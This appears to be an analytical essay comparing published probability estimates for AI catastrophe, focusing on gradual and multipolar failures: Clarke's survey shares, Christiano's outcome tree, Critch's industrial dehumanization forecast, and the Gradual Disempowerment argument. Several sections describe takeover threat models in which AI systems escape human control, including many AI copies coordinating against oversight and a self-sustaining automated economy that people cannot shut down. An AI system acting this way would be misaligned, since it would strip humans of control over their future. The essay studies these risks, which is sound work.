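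If *w* were 0.3 for everyone, a different list would have changed the results by several percentage points. If the survey had offered a single option for misaligned AI systems, next to war, misuse and "other scenarios", the even split would have given misaligned systems 25% instead of 50%. Someone whose underlying belief was 50% would then have reported 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 50 = 42.5%, down from 50%. If the survey had only merged the two parts of "What failure looks like", leaving five options, that person would have reported 47%.

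The share for proxy-driven failure alone is less sensitive. An average answer of 16% corresponds to an underlying belief of about 15.7%, since the answer is already close to the even split. If the survey had listed five specific scenarios instead of "other scenarios", for ten options in all, the average for part 1 would have fallen to about 14%. This assumes that reading about the extra scenarios would not have changed anyone's mind, though it probably would have.

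The fault-tree experiments show that this assumption is the weak point of the calculation. If AI researchers treat a catch-all option as the mechanics did, they gave "other scenarios" too little probability, even though it had the highest average, and assigned some of the missing probability to the five named scenarios. A fuller list might have lowered the share for part 1 by more than two points. It might also have included other gradual or multipolar failures, which would have raised the combined share for such failures even as the share for part 1 fell.

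The averages contain one more hint of partition dependence. The options differed greatly in breadth. Misuse covered nearly every way of deliberately causing an existential catastrophe with AI, while part 1 was narrow because of its exclusion. Yet the average shares were almost the same. We would expect this if people gave some weight to each option simply because it was listed, but it could equally reflect what they believed.

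The published data can't settle the matter. The best test would be to split a group randomly in half, give each half a different version of the list, and compare their answers. Nobody appears to have done this with AI scenarios. A difference would show that the answers were inconsistent, but not which list produced the better ones.

### Multiplying the shares by an overall probability

Turning these shares into unconditional probabilities requires an overall probability of catastrophe, and Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey is one possible source. He sent two questions to about 117 people and received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%.

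He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. His second question was about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

The table below applies the survey's shares for a named scenario to proxy-driven failure, using several possible overall probabilities. The first two rows use the overall probabilities from the survey by Clarke and his co-authors.

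| Overall probability | Share for proxy-driven failure | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (median, Clarke and colleagues) | 10–12.5% (median) | 1–1.3% |
| 23% (mean, Clarke and colleagues) | 15–18% (mean) | 3.5–4.1% |
| 30% (median, Bensinger's second question) | 10–12.5% (median) | 3–3.8% |
| 40% (mean, Bensinger's second question) | 15–18% (mean) | 6–7.2% |
| 40% (mean, Bensinger's second question) | about 33% (part 1 as a share of the three misalignment scenarios) | about 13% |

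The results run from 1% to 13%, even though every row uses the same respondents' opinions about how a catastrophe would happen. The last row uses only the three misalignment scenarios because Bensinger's second question excludes wars and misuse in which AI systems do what their users intend. Part 1 accounts for about a third of those scenarios' combined mean. This row is accurate only if "other scenarios" contained no further cases of misalignment, which is unlikely.

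Proxy-driven failure also fits badly into Bensinger's question. If a company's AI systems maximise profit as instructed, they are arguably doing what the people deploying them wanted, even if millions of such systems together leave humanity without control. One respondent asked whether "wanted" and "intended" referred to people's current values or to the values they would hold after reflection. Much of part 1 might not count if the question meant current values, though most of it probably would if it meant values after reflection.

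Respondents also counted multipolar failures under different questions. One person, who answered 10% to the first question and 5% to the second, had coordination failures in mind for the first, such as nuclear war through mutual deterrence and the "production web", Critch's name for a network of automated companies that escapes human control. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, said the second number was higher partly because aligned systems might always be less capable, in which case competition would lead to disaster.

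Even one person's answer could vary with how they interpreted the question. A respondent who answered 50% to the second question noted that it might include futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and that their answer would fall to about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Clarke's survey had a similar ambiguity, since its definition also covered some catastrophes that better AI would have prevented. The two surveys may not include the same cases of this kind, so these differences may not cancel out.

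Even if the events matched, multiplying the two averages would generally not give the average probability of the scenario. Suppose one researcher puts the overall probability at 50% and gives proxy-driven failure a share of 5%, while another puts the overall probability at 2% and gives it a share of 60%. Their unconditional probabilities of proxy-driven failure are 2.5% and 1.2%, which average 1.85%. But their average overall probability is 26% and their average share is 32.5%, and multiplying these gives 8.45%, more than four times the correct average.

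If the researchers swap shares, so that the more worried one gives 60%, the true average is about 15% and the product of the averages is too low. In general,

**average of (overall × share) = average overall × average share + covariance**

where the covariance is positive if people who think a catastrophe more likely also tend to give the scenario a larger share. Someone with the individual answers to Clarke's survey could calculate it, but the published summary doesn't include it. With shares from one survey and overall probabilities from another, nobody could calculate it at all.

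### Using the shares to set priorities

In 2023, Maxime Riche tried to derive research priorities from the survey. He needed only the shares, so he did not have to find an overall probability. He compared cooperation with the hard part of alignment, and also calculated that partial or naive alignment work would be as important as that hard part. The results were similar when he allowed some scenarios to happen before others. He was especially curious whether technical alignment, governance, cooperation and preventing misuse were all within a factor of ten of one another in importance.

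Clarke doubted that comparing such broad fields made much sense and expected comparisons between specific plans to be more useful. Riche replied that broad comparisons take far less effort to make. He also thought that, unless more reliable information existed elsewhere, the respondents' uncertainty was a reason to spread effort over several fields and look for better estimates rather than discard the shares.

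Riche is right that uncertain estimates can still be the best available, but the survey's averages would pass his factor-of-ten test rather easily. If *w* is 0.3 and there are six options, a scenario that everyone believed to have a 0.5% share would still average about 5.4%. Compared with a scenario at 16.7%, a 33-fold difference in belief would look like a threefold difference in the results. Individual respondents' shares could differ much more than the averages. Suppose one person gives scenario A 70% and scenario B 5%, making A 14 times as likely, and a colleague gives the reverse. Both scenarios then average 37.5%, and neither person would accept that result as a guide to what to work on.

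## Paul Christiano's estimates: dividing bad futures by outcome

In April 2023, Paul Christiano published his probabilities for several kinds of bad outcome from AI. Unlike the shares in Clarke's survey, these probabilities are unconditional. Because they all come from one person, readers can calculate shares from them without combining averages from different groups. Christiano gave no number for "multipolar" or "gradual" failures, because those terms describe how a failure comes about and he sorted futures by how they end.

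Christiano wrote the list largely because people had misinterpreted figures he gave on the podcast Bankless. There he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%, and the chance of disaster soon after human-level AI at up to 50-50. The second figure covers much more than takeover. The confusion continued after he published the list. When he became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, Tom's Hardware's *La sicurezza dell'IA finisce nelle mani della persona giusta (negli USA)* introduced him as someone who had estimated a one-in-two chance of "disaster", and gave the takeover figure only further down.

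### The tree

Christiano's broadest estimate is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The last column shows each probability as a share of that 46%, and the shares don't sum to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Branch | Probability | Share of the 46% |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 48% |
| – by systems that humans build | 15% | 33% |
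| – by later systems that AI builds | 7% | 15% |
| Extinction without a takeover | 9% | 20% |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | 33% |

The 7% is for futures in which the AI systems people build don't take over but build smarter systems, and a takeover happens later. "Other irreversible damage" includes people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during a period of very fast technological change. This branch has a probability of 15%, coincidentally the same as takeover by human-built systems.

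Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, 11% through takeover and 9% in other ways, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% already includes this 20%, because the 11% is part of the takeover branch and the 9% is the extinction branch. In the remaining 26 percentage points, or 57% of his bad futures, most people are still alive after ten years. He thought that survival after a takeover would depend mainly on whether the AI systems cared at least a little about humans.

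He would not call all of this risk "from AI". If AI speeds up technological change and a new weapon then kills everyone, he would blame the weapon, though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. Most of the 46% probably fits the broader definition in Clarke's survey, which puts Christiano at about twice that survey's mean of 23%. His 22% figure covers only takeover, so it should not be compared with the survey's mean, even though the two numbers are almost the same.

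### Where multipolar and gradual failures fit

Christiano's definition of takeover doesn't require violence or a sudden event, so it includes people gradually handing over their influence until AI systems that don't share their values govern the world. A permanent dystopia that develops through many small steps belongs under other irreversible damage. The estimate for multipolar and gradual failures therefore depends on how much of each category one counts.

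| Branches counted in full | Probability | Share of the 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | 33% |
| Other irreversible damage, takeover by later systems | 22% | 48% |
| Other irreversible damage, all takeovers | 37% | 80% |
| All branches | 46% | 100% |

Counting every branch would mean treating all the wars and terrorist attacks as multipolar, which is possible for wars between states but hard to justify for terrorism. The figure could also fall below 33%, because other irreversible damage includes failures that are neither multipolar nor gradual, such as a dictator using AI to seize power overnight and then ruling forever. The tree therefore allows anything from 0% to 100%. A range of 33% to 80% assumes that all the other irreversible damage counts and that extinction without a takeover does not.

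Christiano's other work gives some reason to place multipolar failure towards the upper end. Both parts of "What failure looks like" involve many AI systems. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also described his typical future as one in which groups of humans keep competing economically and militarily, with AI systems doing more and more of the competing. The upper end is harder to defend for gradual failure, because the influence-seeking systems in part 2 take over abruptly. He did not divide the 22% between fast and slow takeovers.

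The 46% would also exclude a loss of control that takes 30 years if it is still reversible when the ten-year window closes. Christiano probably thought this made little difference. He expected the world to be changing so fast by then that a lot would happen within ten years, and he placed almost all the takeover risk in that period.

One reader objected to the word "irreversibly". If AI kept a dictator in power for a thousand years and humanity then got another chance, the future would be neither good nor irreversibly damaged, so it would not fit any branch of the tree. The same could be true of some gradual failures, at least if people later regained their influence.

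Christiano's estimates reflected his view that the world was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, because no outside feedback loop corrects those. This is close to an argument for worrying about gradual failure, since people who lose influence a little at a time may never get as obvious a reason to change course as the survivors of a war or an epidemic do.

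### How much depends on people's efforts

The 22% accounts for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. In the discussion under the list, another participant put the risk of disaster at 95% or more if those efforts were inadequate, and thought most of the uncertainty was about how governments and companies would react. Christiano replied that with no effort at all, he would put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50%, compared with 15% overall. If people never made any effort, an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

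These conditions differ because efforts can be large and still inadequate, and assuming they are inadequate already assumes much of the bad result. Christiano also admitted that "no effort" was not a fully coherent scenario, since it is hard to separate government policy from the voluntary measures companies would take anyway. Still, he saw a real disagreement. He had very little idea how serious the takeover problem would turn out to be, and no argument had persuaded him that takeover was a very strong default.

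His answer shows why structural risk has no branch of its own. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that competition between companies and countries prevents any real effort to avoid a takeover. If the risk of takeover is then 50%, those cases contribute 0.10 × 50 = 5 percentage points, a third of his 15% for human-built systems. The resulting takeovers belong to the same branch as those that happen despite every precaution.

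The shares also depend on how hard the technical problem is. Christiano thought that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. With takeover at 44% and the other branches unchanged, the total probability of a bad future rises to 68%, and the share of other irreversible damage drops from 33% to 22%.

### Half a significant figure

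Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having 0.5 significant figures. They were best guesses rather than outputs of a calibrated model. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. If his 15% for other irreversible damage varied in the same proportion, it would range from about 10% to 20%. With the other branches fixed, its share of the total would range from 24% to 39%.

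Of these estimates, only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI systems had much to do with Christiano's work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. On the other questions he was "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing". Gradual failures that don't end in takeover all fall under his category of other irreversible damage, and his estimate for that category was one of those he trusted least.

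### Two other ways of dividing the risk

A commenter on the list, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replied with a different split: 24% for takeover, 31% for doom (which includes takeover), 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for "???". He first estimated a 60% chance that people would solve AI alignment before AI systems could take over the world. He then allowed a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe through misuse. Finally, he assigned 33% to events not fitting his categories very well.

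His figures match the following calculation, in which 0.67 is the chance that the categories fit and 0.9 the chance of avoiding a catastrophe through misuse:

- **Takeover:** 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 24%
- **Misuse:** 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 7%
- **Fine:** 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 36%

Takeover therefore accounts for about 77% of the commenter's probability of doom, compared with 48% of Christiano's probability of a bad future. The commenter said that, apart from the 33%, they differed mainly because he was more sceptical of existential risks other than takeover. He thought the world was very robust and would take active effort to derail. If he is right, a gradual failure that nobody intends is unlikely. But he also agreed when Christiano replied that the world was not robust against "other failures", so it isn't clear how much they disagreed.

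The 33% could also include gradual failures. If half of those futures were bad, the commenter's total for bad futures would be about 47%, almost the same as Christiano's, and takeover would account for about half of it. The commenter noticed that many of the numbers were similar, and guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject.

A review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, puts the emphasis elsewhere. The reviewer gave a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about 8% that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. He got the 2.6% by multiplying the chances that five safeguards in a row fail:

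| Step towards catastrophe | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods do not align them either | 30% |
| People do not shut AI down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

The product is very sensitive to small changes, and raising both 30% figures to 40% nearly doubles it, to 4.6%. The steps also describe a particular kind of failure, in which an AI system tries something terrible, narrowly fails, and gives people a chance to react. A gradual loss of influence may not include a near miss. The reviewer gave no such calculation for his 8%, and a process that disempowers people without anyone intending it doesn't fit well under "using" AI to disempower them.

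| | Takeover or other catastrophe from misaligned AI | Other catastrophes | Share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 22% | 24% | 48% |
| The commenter | 24% | 7%, plus an unknown part of the 33% | up to 77% |
| The reviewer | 2.6% | about 8% | about 25% |

The "other catastrophes" differ in each row. Christiano included unwise commitments and permanent dystopias, the commenter named only misuse, and the reviewer meant other ways of using AI to kill or disempower people. The reviewer also thought most of the value at stake would be lost through futures that were merely much worse than they could have been, and neither of his percentages covers those futures.

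### What Christiano has said since

By late 2026, Christiano expected dangerous AI much sooner than he had in his interview with Patel, when he gave powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) contrasted his new warning with his long-held belief that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people could make it safe.

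Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If nothing happens in the first year, the risk averages about 6% a year over the following two, so he expected the danger to grow. His 2023 estimate was also 15%, but it covered takeover by human-built systems at any time.

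In lectures that November, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high" but said any number would be someone's subjective opinion. He thought the odds would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. This is close to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover.

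A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned this into a single figure. But Christiano had only said that the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, which is also true of his 4% estimate from September if one compares ratios, since 10% is 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%.

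Even so, his estimate may well have risen in those two months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems' results in mathematics and computer science research, and reports that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled, had considerably changed his mind about how quickly things could go. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

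The danger Christiano described in 2026 begins when AI systems automate AI research, which could produce superintelligent systems within months. Many copies of an AI system might then act together against human control. This failure would be fast, but it would be multipolar only if the coordinated copies count as separate actors. His newer percentages cover loss of control and takeover, but do not update his 2023 figures for extinction without a takeover or for other irreversible damage. If a takeover in the next few years has become more likely, slower failures have less time to become irreversible first. Their share of the total risk would then fall even if he thought them as dangerous as before.

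## Andrew Critch's estimates: gradual extinction after sudden loss of control

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published his estimates in a 2024 post explaining why he had started a healthcare company. He gave a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems and goes extinct as a result. He gave an additional 50% chance that humanity survives that period but gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and goes extinct anyway, a process he calls industrial dehumanization. The second outcome can happen only if the first does not, so the two estimates add up to 85%, leaving a 15% chance that humanity survives. Unlike Christiano, Critch separately estimates the chance of a failure that is both multipolar and gradual, and that estimate is the largest in his forecast.

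He attached dates to 80% of each kind of extinction:

| Outcome | Probability | Portion with dates | Extinction becomes unavoidable | Last people die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control | 35% | 28% | by 2030 | before 2040 |
| Industrial dehumanization | 50% | 40% | 2030–2040 | 2040–2050 |
| Survival | 15% | – | – | – |

The dated portions add up to 68%. In the discussion under the post, however, Critch put the chance that everyone is dead by 2050 at about 85%, which implies that the other 17 percentage points also fall by then. He gave no calculation for either the 35% or the 50%.

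Critch's numbers cover only extinction, so they leave out futures in which people survive without any real influence. One reader thought that even success, as Critch described it, sounded like keeping the Earth as a retirement home. If people survive without real influence in some of the remaining 15%, his probability of an existential catastrophe is higher than 85%. On extinction alone, he is also much further from Christiano, who gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI. Semafor reported in September 2026 that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk of human extinction "not unreasonable".

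### How an economy could stop needing people

Critch published an early version of this scenario in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, a "production web" of automated companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and manufacturing comes to supply all its own needs. In one variant, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. By the time people ask their governments to shut the web down, doing so would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

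Critch describes competition as a control loop that keeps replacing slower ways of producing things, including human labor, with faster ones.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, gave the production web a place in a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley. Their taxonomy sorts harms by who is accountable, starting with whether any identifiable group is primarily responsible for the technology. If there is none, the harm belongs under "diffusion of responsibility". Their real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage. Critch and Russell describe how the production web could reach a point where they can't:

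1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who use it.
2. Institutions hand over control to AI step by step. Competition rewards those that automate internally and those that prefer to deal with other automated companies, which negotiate faster.
3. People fail to agree on when and how much to slow down.
4. The companies come to need people neither as workers nor as customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and eventually they become harmful.

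Unlike the 2021 versions, the 2023 version leaves open the possibility that people shut the web down and survive, though with decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. So someone could accept all four steps and still put the probability of extinction well below 50%.

The 2024 post divides industries into a *machine economy* and a *human economy*. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people but not machines, and includes healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. The division depends on whom an industry serves, so a hospital run entirely by AI would still belong to the human economy. Critch expects the machine economy to grow while the human economy declines, until pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict kills everyone.

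*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but by then they are a small minority of consumers and voters. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture, though nobody intended to kill them.

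### Why anyone would allow it

A reader of the 2021 essay asked how the production web would hurt the people who own it. The reader argued that a company whose AI systems faithfully serve its shareholders would also be fully automated and trade in the same network, and asked at what point that company would use its resources against the shareholders' interests.

In a 2024 post, Critch suggests that some owners won't mind. He expects 1–10% of people to willingly tolerate the dehumanization of the economy and to gain power from it, until AI systems replace them too. He calls their attitude "successionism", meaning that they accept machines as a successor species and foresee that this will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes.

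Critch lists a range of motives. Some people care more about their own goals, or their group's, than about humanity, and others can't see past a short-term goal. Some think humanity deserves punishment. Others would sacrifice it for a transhumanist future, for an AI system they love, or because they see AI systems as humanity's children. These people could cooperate without agreeing on a reason. Their AI systems could also be perfectly obedient, so he thinks solving the technical problem of controlling AI would reduce the early risk but not this one.

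Critch's evidence comes from talking to hundreds of colleagues. He believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. He published no count, and a person who says in conversation that humanity doesn't deserve to survive might never act on that view. Critch uses the same range for humanity as a whole, but AI developers are a poor sample of humanity.

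Even if the range is right, a minority's influence depends on how fast its wealth and power grow. Suppose that successionists own 5% of the world's capital and automate without restraint, so that their capital grows by 40% a year while everyone else's grows by 10%. They would own half the world's capital after about 12 years, roughly the timescale Critch has in mind. If their capital grew by 15% a year instead, it would take about 66 years. Both calculations assume that the other 95% of owners never tax, regulate or stop them.

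### What the 50% leaves out

When a reader asked whether the two kinds of extinction required different AI capabilities, Critch explained how he separates them. He counts extinction towards the 35% if it results from people losing control of an early AGI system, even if it happens through industrial dehumanization. He considers the loss of control the main cause, since people can't prevent the extinction after that point. The 50% covers only extinction through industrial dehumanization without an earlier loss of control.

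As with proxy-driven failure in Clarke's survey, the resulting 50% is lower than the probability that the gradual process plays a part. If, say, a fifth of Critch's early cases ended through industrial dehumanization, the total probability of extinction that way would be 50% + 0.2 × 35% = 57%.

The rule is harder to apply to scenarios that fall between the two categories. In the production web scenario, people also discover that they can no longer stop the companies. If several AI systems escaped control one after another during the 2030s while running most of industry, one forecaster might classify this as an early loss of control and another as industrial dehumanization.

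### The competing-risks formula

Write E for extinction through early loss of control and G for gradual extinction without it. G can happen only if people escape E, so

**P(G) = (1 − P(E)) × P(G | not E)**

or in words, the unconditional probability of gradual failure equals the chance of escaping the early failure times the chance of gradual failure given that escape. Critch's figures give 0.50 = 0.65 × P(G | not E), so the conditional probability is 50/65, or about 77%. This differs from the share of gradual failure in his total risk, which is 50/85, or about 59%. The 77% expresses what he expects to happen in a world that has got through the first AGI systems, and the 59% also depends on how dangerous he thinks those systems are.

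Holding the 77% fixed and changing only the early risk gives the following results:

| Early risk | Gradual extinction | Survival | Gradual share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 21% | 87% |
| 20% | 62% | 18% | 75% |
| 35% (Critch) | 50% | 15% | 59% |
| 60% | 31% | 9% | 34% |

The probability of gradual extinction falls from 69% to 31% with no change in opinion about automated industries. Two people who published these figures would disagree only about the first AGI systems, though they would seem to disagree about gradual failure.

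The formula also helps explain why Critch works on the gradual risk. Removing the early risk entirely would raise the chance of survival from 15% to only 23%, because humanity would probably still die out later. Removing the gradual risk would raise it to 65%. This comparison depends heavily on the 77% figure, which Critch supported with a story and personal impressions.

In reality, the 77% probably wouldn't stay fixed. Critch thinks that government regulation banning fully automated AI research could reduce the early risk, and that global coordination could protect the human economy. A world capable of one is more likely to be capable of the other. Suppose there is an even chance that the world turns out to be competent or careless:

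| | Early risk | Gradual risk after escape | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent world | 10% | 70% | 27% |
| Careless world | 60% | 92.5% | 3% |
| Average | 35% | 77% | 15% |

These invented figures reproduce Critch's forecast. But if people could make sure the world was competent, the chance of survival would be 27%, compared with 21% in the calculation that lowers the early risk to 10% and keeps the 77% unchanged. The dependence could also run the other way, because if AI systems turn out to be easy to control, successionists will have obedient systems to work with.

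### Objections

The reader who asked about capabilities doubted that industrial dehumanization would be what killed everyone. The reader argued that the technology it requires would also make attack much easier than defence, so someone using that technology, deliberately or accidentally, would probably kill everyone first, even if people had nominally solved the control problem. Critch agreed that an extinction completed within the next decade would most likely begin with loss of control, but pointed out that his gradual scenario might not finish until 2050.

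That answers the point about timing but not the one about misuse. Critch's three outcomes already add up to 100%, so they leave no separate probability for a sudden catastrophe caused by people using obedient AI systems. Armed conflict is among the listed ways that industrial dehumanization could kill people, but a terrorist attack or an accident might be unrelated to a shrinking human economy. Treating misuse as another competing risk would lower the estimate for gradual extinction. If misuse killed everyone in 20% of the worlds that escaped the early danger, and 77% of the remaining worlds gradually went extinct, the probability of gradual extinction would be 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.77 ≈ 40%.

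In another objection, a commenter observed that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. Lack of political support would therefore be less of an obstacle than getting people to agree that extinction was approaching and on which policies would prevent it. AI could help with both, and a gradual process would give it many years to do so. Critch does not seem to have replied.

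His earlier stories contain a partial response. In the 2023 version, auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and people recognise the danger only when they depend on the companies for their basic needs. But the main problem in that story is late recognition, and the story doesn't require any successionists. People could also work on that problem, for example by improving audits. If opponents of extinction could use the extra years to reduce the 77% to 20%, Critch's figure for gradual extinction would fall to 13%, and its share of the total risk to 27%.

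The same reader who raised the capabilities objection asked how people could keep laws favouring human industries if they had no economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people have to keep some of that power to avoid extinction. He thinks healthcare is one industry where people still have some, because patients are its final customers. He put humanity's chance of keeping enough of this power at about 15%, the same as its chance of survival.

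Participants also disagreed about the early risk. One commenter, whose probabilities were lower than Critch's, shared his doubt that near-term loss of control was the larger danger. The commenter thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, would be relatively easy to prevent if people were frightened enough. Another participant answered that the leaders of the major AI companies were trying to bring one about. Two people who disagree about this risk will also get different probabilities of gradual extinction from the formula, even if they agree about everything that comes afterwards.

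### The forecast since 2024

Critch gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance before the end of 2029. He said debate was unlikely to change his mind, and cited years of AI research and over a decade of private forecasting practice, which readers can't check.

By most accounts, 2025 passed without AGI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) still treated it as a future event, although it quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. AGI's failure to arrive in 2025 is only weak evidence against Critch, since he gave it a 20% chance that year. If his 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 included that 20%, removing 2025 leaves a 60/80 = 75% chance of AGI between 2026 and the end of 2029.

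His extinction forecasts are harder to check in time to be useful. The 28% by 2030 refers to developments that make extinction unavoidable, and people might not recognise them when they happen. In the production web story, the characters can also hardly perceive the turning point.

Critch does not seem to have published revised probabilities. The show notes for *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira*, a November 2024 episode of the Doom Debates podcast, repeat the 85% and name industrial dehumanization as the scenario he finds most likely. Critch and Tsimerman gave no probabilities in 2025, and they sorted extinctions by whether anyone intended to kill. Under that rule, extinction would be unintentional if it came from an economy run by successionists who merely tolerated it, but could be intentional if it came from successionists who wanted to punish humanity. They also left out extinction through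 falling birth rates, because it involves no killing. Critch's 50% could include all of these cases, so probabilities for the 2025 categories would not directly show whether he had changed his mind.

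## What an estimate of gradual disempowerment has to assume

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 50% for industrial dehumanization but give no probability of their own. They call the risk "substantial" and think it could plausibly end in extinction. Much of their argument is that if societies come to rely less on human labour and thought, their institutions will serve people less well. Anyone who wants a probability has to estimate how likely that shift is, and then how likely the harms are to follow from it.

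The paper sets out its case in six claims. To put numbers on it, a chain of five premises is more convenient:

1. AI replaces most human labour and judgement in the economy, culture and government.
2. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people, and will serve them much less once they don't.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that hold back.
4. When people lose influence over one system, they lose it faster over the others.
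5. The result is permanent, and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

Nobody has to seize power in this story, and every AI system in it can follow its instructions.

### Replacement and dependence

Many people reject the argument at the start because an economy doesn't have a fixed number of jobs. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, accepted on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there will in principle always be some wage at which it pays to employ a person. But he said the trouble and risk of employing people can outweigh what they produce. Businesses don't want to hire 12-year-olds, for example, even for a dollar an hour. The host, Rob Wiblin, thought the new jobs economists expect would mainly delay the problem, since machines might eventually do everything people do for less than it costs to feed a person.

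The argument assumes that employers and governments would lose little if people stopped working, which could be true even if some people still had jobs. People whose work is worth almost nothing can't achieve much by going on strike. Such a fall in the value of labour would break a long pattern, since labour's share of US economic output has stayed at around 60% for over a century despite a great deal of automation. Kulveit and co-authors attribute this stability to earlier machines taking over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to know what to calculate. The probability of a break depends on how likely AI is to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, including the new work that automation creates.

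The most original part of the paper is its premise that people influence institutions not only explicitly, by voting, boycotting or striking, but also implicitly, because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an ideology that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread an ideology without human believers, it could do more harm before it died out.

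As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. These states can be less responsive to the public. But they still need people to run them, and no historical case shows what happens when a state no longer depends on people at all.

One objection is that people would own the AI systems and receive the profits. In the excerpts published with Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud answers with the example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also doubts that a small group of owners who produce nothing and don't understand the economy could rely on others to respect their property. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go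 on collecting a small rent forever.

The example of the aristocrats only partly supports his view. By Duvenaud's own account, they ended up a little poorer in a much richer country, far from starving. The paper calls this *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence, and distinguishes it from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and co-authors consider even the relative kind an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends.

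### Competition and resistance

People have sometimes declined to use a technology that would have benefited them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power in countries like the US, that fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that ethical concerns have prevented human cloning. He offers these examples as reasons to think society might correct AI systems that seek power, but they are also reasons to doubt that competition always forces people to adopt a useful technology.

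Kulveit and colleagues reply that the more a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have least influence. They therefore expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, which could still be useful while people look for something better. The 80,000 Hours profile adds that the first companies and politicians to rely on AI will experience success rather than disempowerment. Later, a company's share price may collapse if its board overrules AI advisers that had a better strategy.

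A country loses very little by giving up cloning, so this precedent is weak evidence that people would give up cheap labour. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, because states had strong military reasons to want them. But only governments can realistically build nuclear weapons, while nearly every business could use AI labour.

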